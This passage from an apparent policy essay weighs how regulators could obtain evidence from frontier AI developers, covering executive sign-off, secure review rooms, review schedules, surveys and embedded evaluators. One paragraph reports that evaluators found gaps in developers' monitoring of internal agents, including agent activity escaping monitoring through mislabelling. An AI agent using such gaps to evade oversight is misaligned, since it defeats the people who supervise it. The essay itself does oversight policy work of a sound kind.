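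Proposals differ on whose name should be on the answer. The DeepMind case's reviewers think a safety case should list the company as its author, not individual employees, because the company takes responsibility for the release and people find criticism of their own work uncomfortable. Charnock and colleagues want a senior employee to be formally accountable for the company's response to outside evaluators. A regulator could satisfy both by leaving the engineers unnamed and requiring a signature from an executive with the power to delay the release.

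That executive could sign a specific statement: "I asked the teams responsible whether they know of evidence against this answer, and it includes everything they told me." An executive who had never asked could not honestly sign it. But lawyers would probably check every sentence, which would make answers slower and more cautious.

### Trade secrets

Records reveal more than descriptions do, so developers will object that sharing them would expose trade secrets or help attackers. But many companies have already accepted in principle that governments may see more than the public. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) quotes a commitment by sixteen companies that they should still give trusted bodies, including their home governments, details that are too sensitive to publish.

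The industry has also started to sort information by how dangerous it is. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* would make harmless example test questions public and restrict those containing hazardous information to trusted readers. This is sensible, but a regulator should not let a company alone decide which tier its own failures belong in.

Reviewers could read the most sensitive records in a secure room at the company. Charnock and colleagues point to two precedents. Banks must give European Central Bank inspectors a lockable room, and the inspectors have read-only access to the relevant systems. In American patent cases, experts may study a company's source code on its secured computers but may not take copies away.

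Experts who review documents in a secure room have to travel, may not be able to use their own analysis software, and cannot later check their memory against the documents. The company could keep a sealed copy of everything the experts saw, so that later investigators could tell whether the records had changed.

The risk of leaks is real, even if developers also use it as an excuse. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys earlier that year. The key was for publicly available models, and METR believed the thieves had reached nothing sensitive. But a reviewer with access to several companies' secrets is an attractive target.

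Demanding records can also discourage people from keeping them. Charnock and colleagues warn that employees may move sensitive discussions to places that evaluators cannot see. Lawyers are also wary of creating documents because a court may order a company to hand them over, as an American court did with a consultant's report on a data breach at the bank Capital One. A regulator can require developers to always keep a few specific records, such as records of changes to test environments, and use interviews and its own tests for the rest.

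If a developer withholds evidence, it should at least say that the evidence exists and which claim depends on it. The regulator can then treat that claim as unsupported until a trusted person has read the evidence.

### Keeping up with new models

Reviews are slow compared with the pace of new models. The outside review of DeepMind's case took about four person-months for a single round. METR published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on 20 October and 5 November. Between the report and those reviews, METR also published an evaluation of another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5.

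One solution is to make each closure depend on the facts that justified it. A closure note for the test environments, for example, would lapse if the developer connected them to a new tool. Charnock and colleagues suggest another review after events such as a large increase in a model's abilities, a change in its permissions or monitoring, or a serious incident. In their paper on internal deployments, they propose a simpler rule for some test scores, which developers would report after each major model update or every 90 days, whichever comes first.

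A developer then doesn't have to start from scratch each time. METR (2026) reports that when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI supplied updated answers to key parts of an earlier questionnaire. This saves work, but it also lets a developer answer "no material change", which may be the easiest boilerplate answer to give. The regulator should ask for a list of all changes that bear on the claim and decide for itself which are material.

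It also needs to keep every version of an answer. METR (2026) is a useful model. METR reviewed the February and March versions of Anthropic's sabotage report separately, and each published review has an appendix on how the two reviews differed. This lets readers see what changed during the exchange without searching other files, which readers of FAA issue papers sometimes have to do.

If regulators tie every question to a model's release, the questions arrive when safety staff are busiest, and staff may rush their answers to avoid delaying the launch. A fixed quarterly date would spread the work but might come weeks after a dangerous change. Regulators could ask routine questions quarterly and ask others immediately only after events on an agreed list, though they would depend on the developer to report those events.

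Regular dates also give developers time to tidy up their records. Nuclear safeguards inspectors, the FDA and British food hygiene officers all make some visits unannounced. For an AI company, a surprise visit could mean finding staff at short notice, arranging security clearance and perhaps interrupting a large training run. A less disruptive option would be an unannounced request for one existing record, due the next day. The developer would have little time to improve that record, and it would have reason to keep all its records in order because it could not predict which one the regulator would request. It would sometimes miss the deadline for innocent reasons, so regulators should not give much weight to a single late reply.

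### Written questions or people inside the company?

The simplest of several alternative ways to give outsiders information is a public survey. The Future of Life Institute (2025) sends AI companies questions about their safety practices and planned to publish all the answers in full. Anyone can then check the answers against other information about the company. But the institute tells companies not to include anything confidential, so the survey cannot provide most of the records that would show whether a doubtful claim is true.

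In 2025 OpenAI privately answered METR's "assurance checklist" about GPT-5. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers increased METR's confidence that the test results were not misleading. However, METR's Lucas Sato said that the checklist's specific wording was among the material removed from the public report. Outsiders therefore cannot apply the screening test to the questions.

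For a later report, METR sent a detailed questionnaire to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI about their models' abilities, internal use and monitoring. Charnock and colleagues report that the four companies revealed information that was not in their public documents, and that METR did not need the companies' approval to publish. The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol was less independent in this respect, because OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post.

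METR has since organised its questions around three subjects in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. The first is what a developer's own incidents reveal about its models, and whether training may be hiding evidence of something worse. The second is whether AI agents inside the company could do serious harm undetected. The third is how far AI is speeding up the company's research. These subjects are well chosen, but a regulator would need to ask many narrower questions about each before a developer had to produce a particular record.

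Charnock, Williams and their co-authors prefer to put independent evaluators inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk staff. The evaluators could question employees, read documents and test systems directly, then compare what they learned from each. They would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company could remove sensitive information but not merely embarrassing findings, and the evaluators would state whether a redaction affected their conclusions.

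The best argument for this design is that people have already used it to find flaws in developers' monitoring. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors its internal agents and found that some agent activity could escape monitoring because the system labelled it wrongly. METR called one such flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without knowledge of Anthropic's systems, so a regulator would hardly have known to ask about it in a letter. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring, also in three weeks.

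Embedded evaluators have weaknesses that a written request does not. Few people are qualified, and those who spend years in a company's offices may become too sympathetic to it. Testing live systems can set off false alarms or disrupt other work. The arrangement is voluntary so far. By September 2026, nobody seemed to have tried embedded testing of the security controls around agents, which the three-round illustration covers.

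| Design | What it does best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public survey | Lets anyone check the answers | Leaves out confidential evidence |
| Reporting template | Makes companies comparable and gaps obvious | Covers only what its designers thought of |
| Private questionnaire | Reaches non-public information | Answers are hard to verify |
| Embedded evaluators | Find problems nobody had thought to ask about | Few qualified people, and reliance on the company's cooperation |
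| Formal written request | Commits the company to an answer that can lead to a fine | The regulator must already know what to ask |

The formal request and the embedded evaluator make up for each other's main weakness. An evaluator who finds an untested environment could report it to the regulator, which could then demand the records and set a deadline. Charnock and colleagues would send the government only particularly serious or unresolved concerns that other forms of oversight had failed to deal with. This restriction would keep companies more willing to admit evaluators, but the regulator might hear of a problem months after it could have asked about it. As a compromise, the regulator could receive a quarterly list of open findings without the confidential details.

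None of these designs makes a developer wait for an adequate answer before it releases a model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed that regulators might eventually authorise high-risk models before release and require more tests or safeguards if the evidence was weak. Governments could also refuse advanced AI chips to companies that would not take part. Requiring approval would give developers a real reason to answer, but it would also delay some safe models and require new laws in most places. Regulators would still need to ask good questions, since the 787's batteries were approved under a similar system without a test for the failure that later grounded the fleet.
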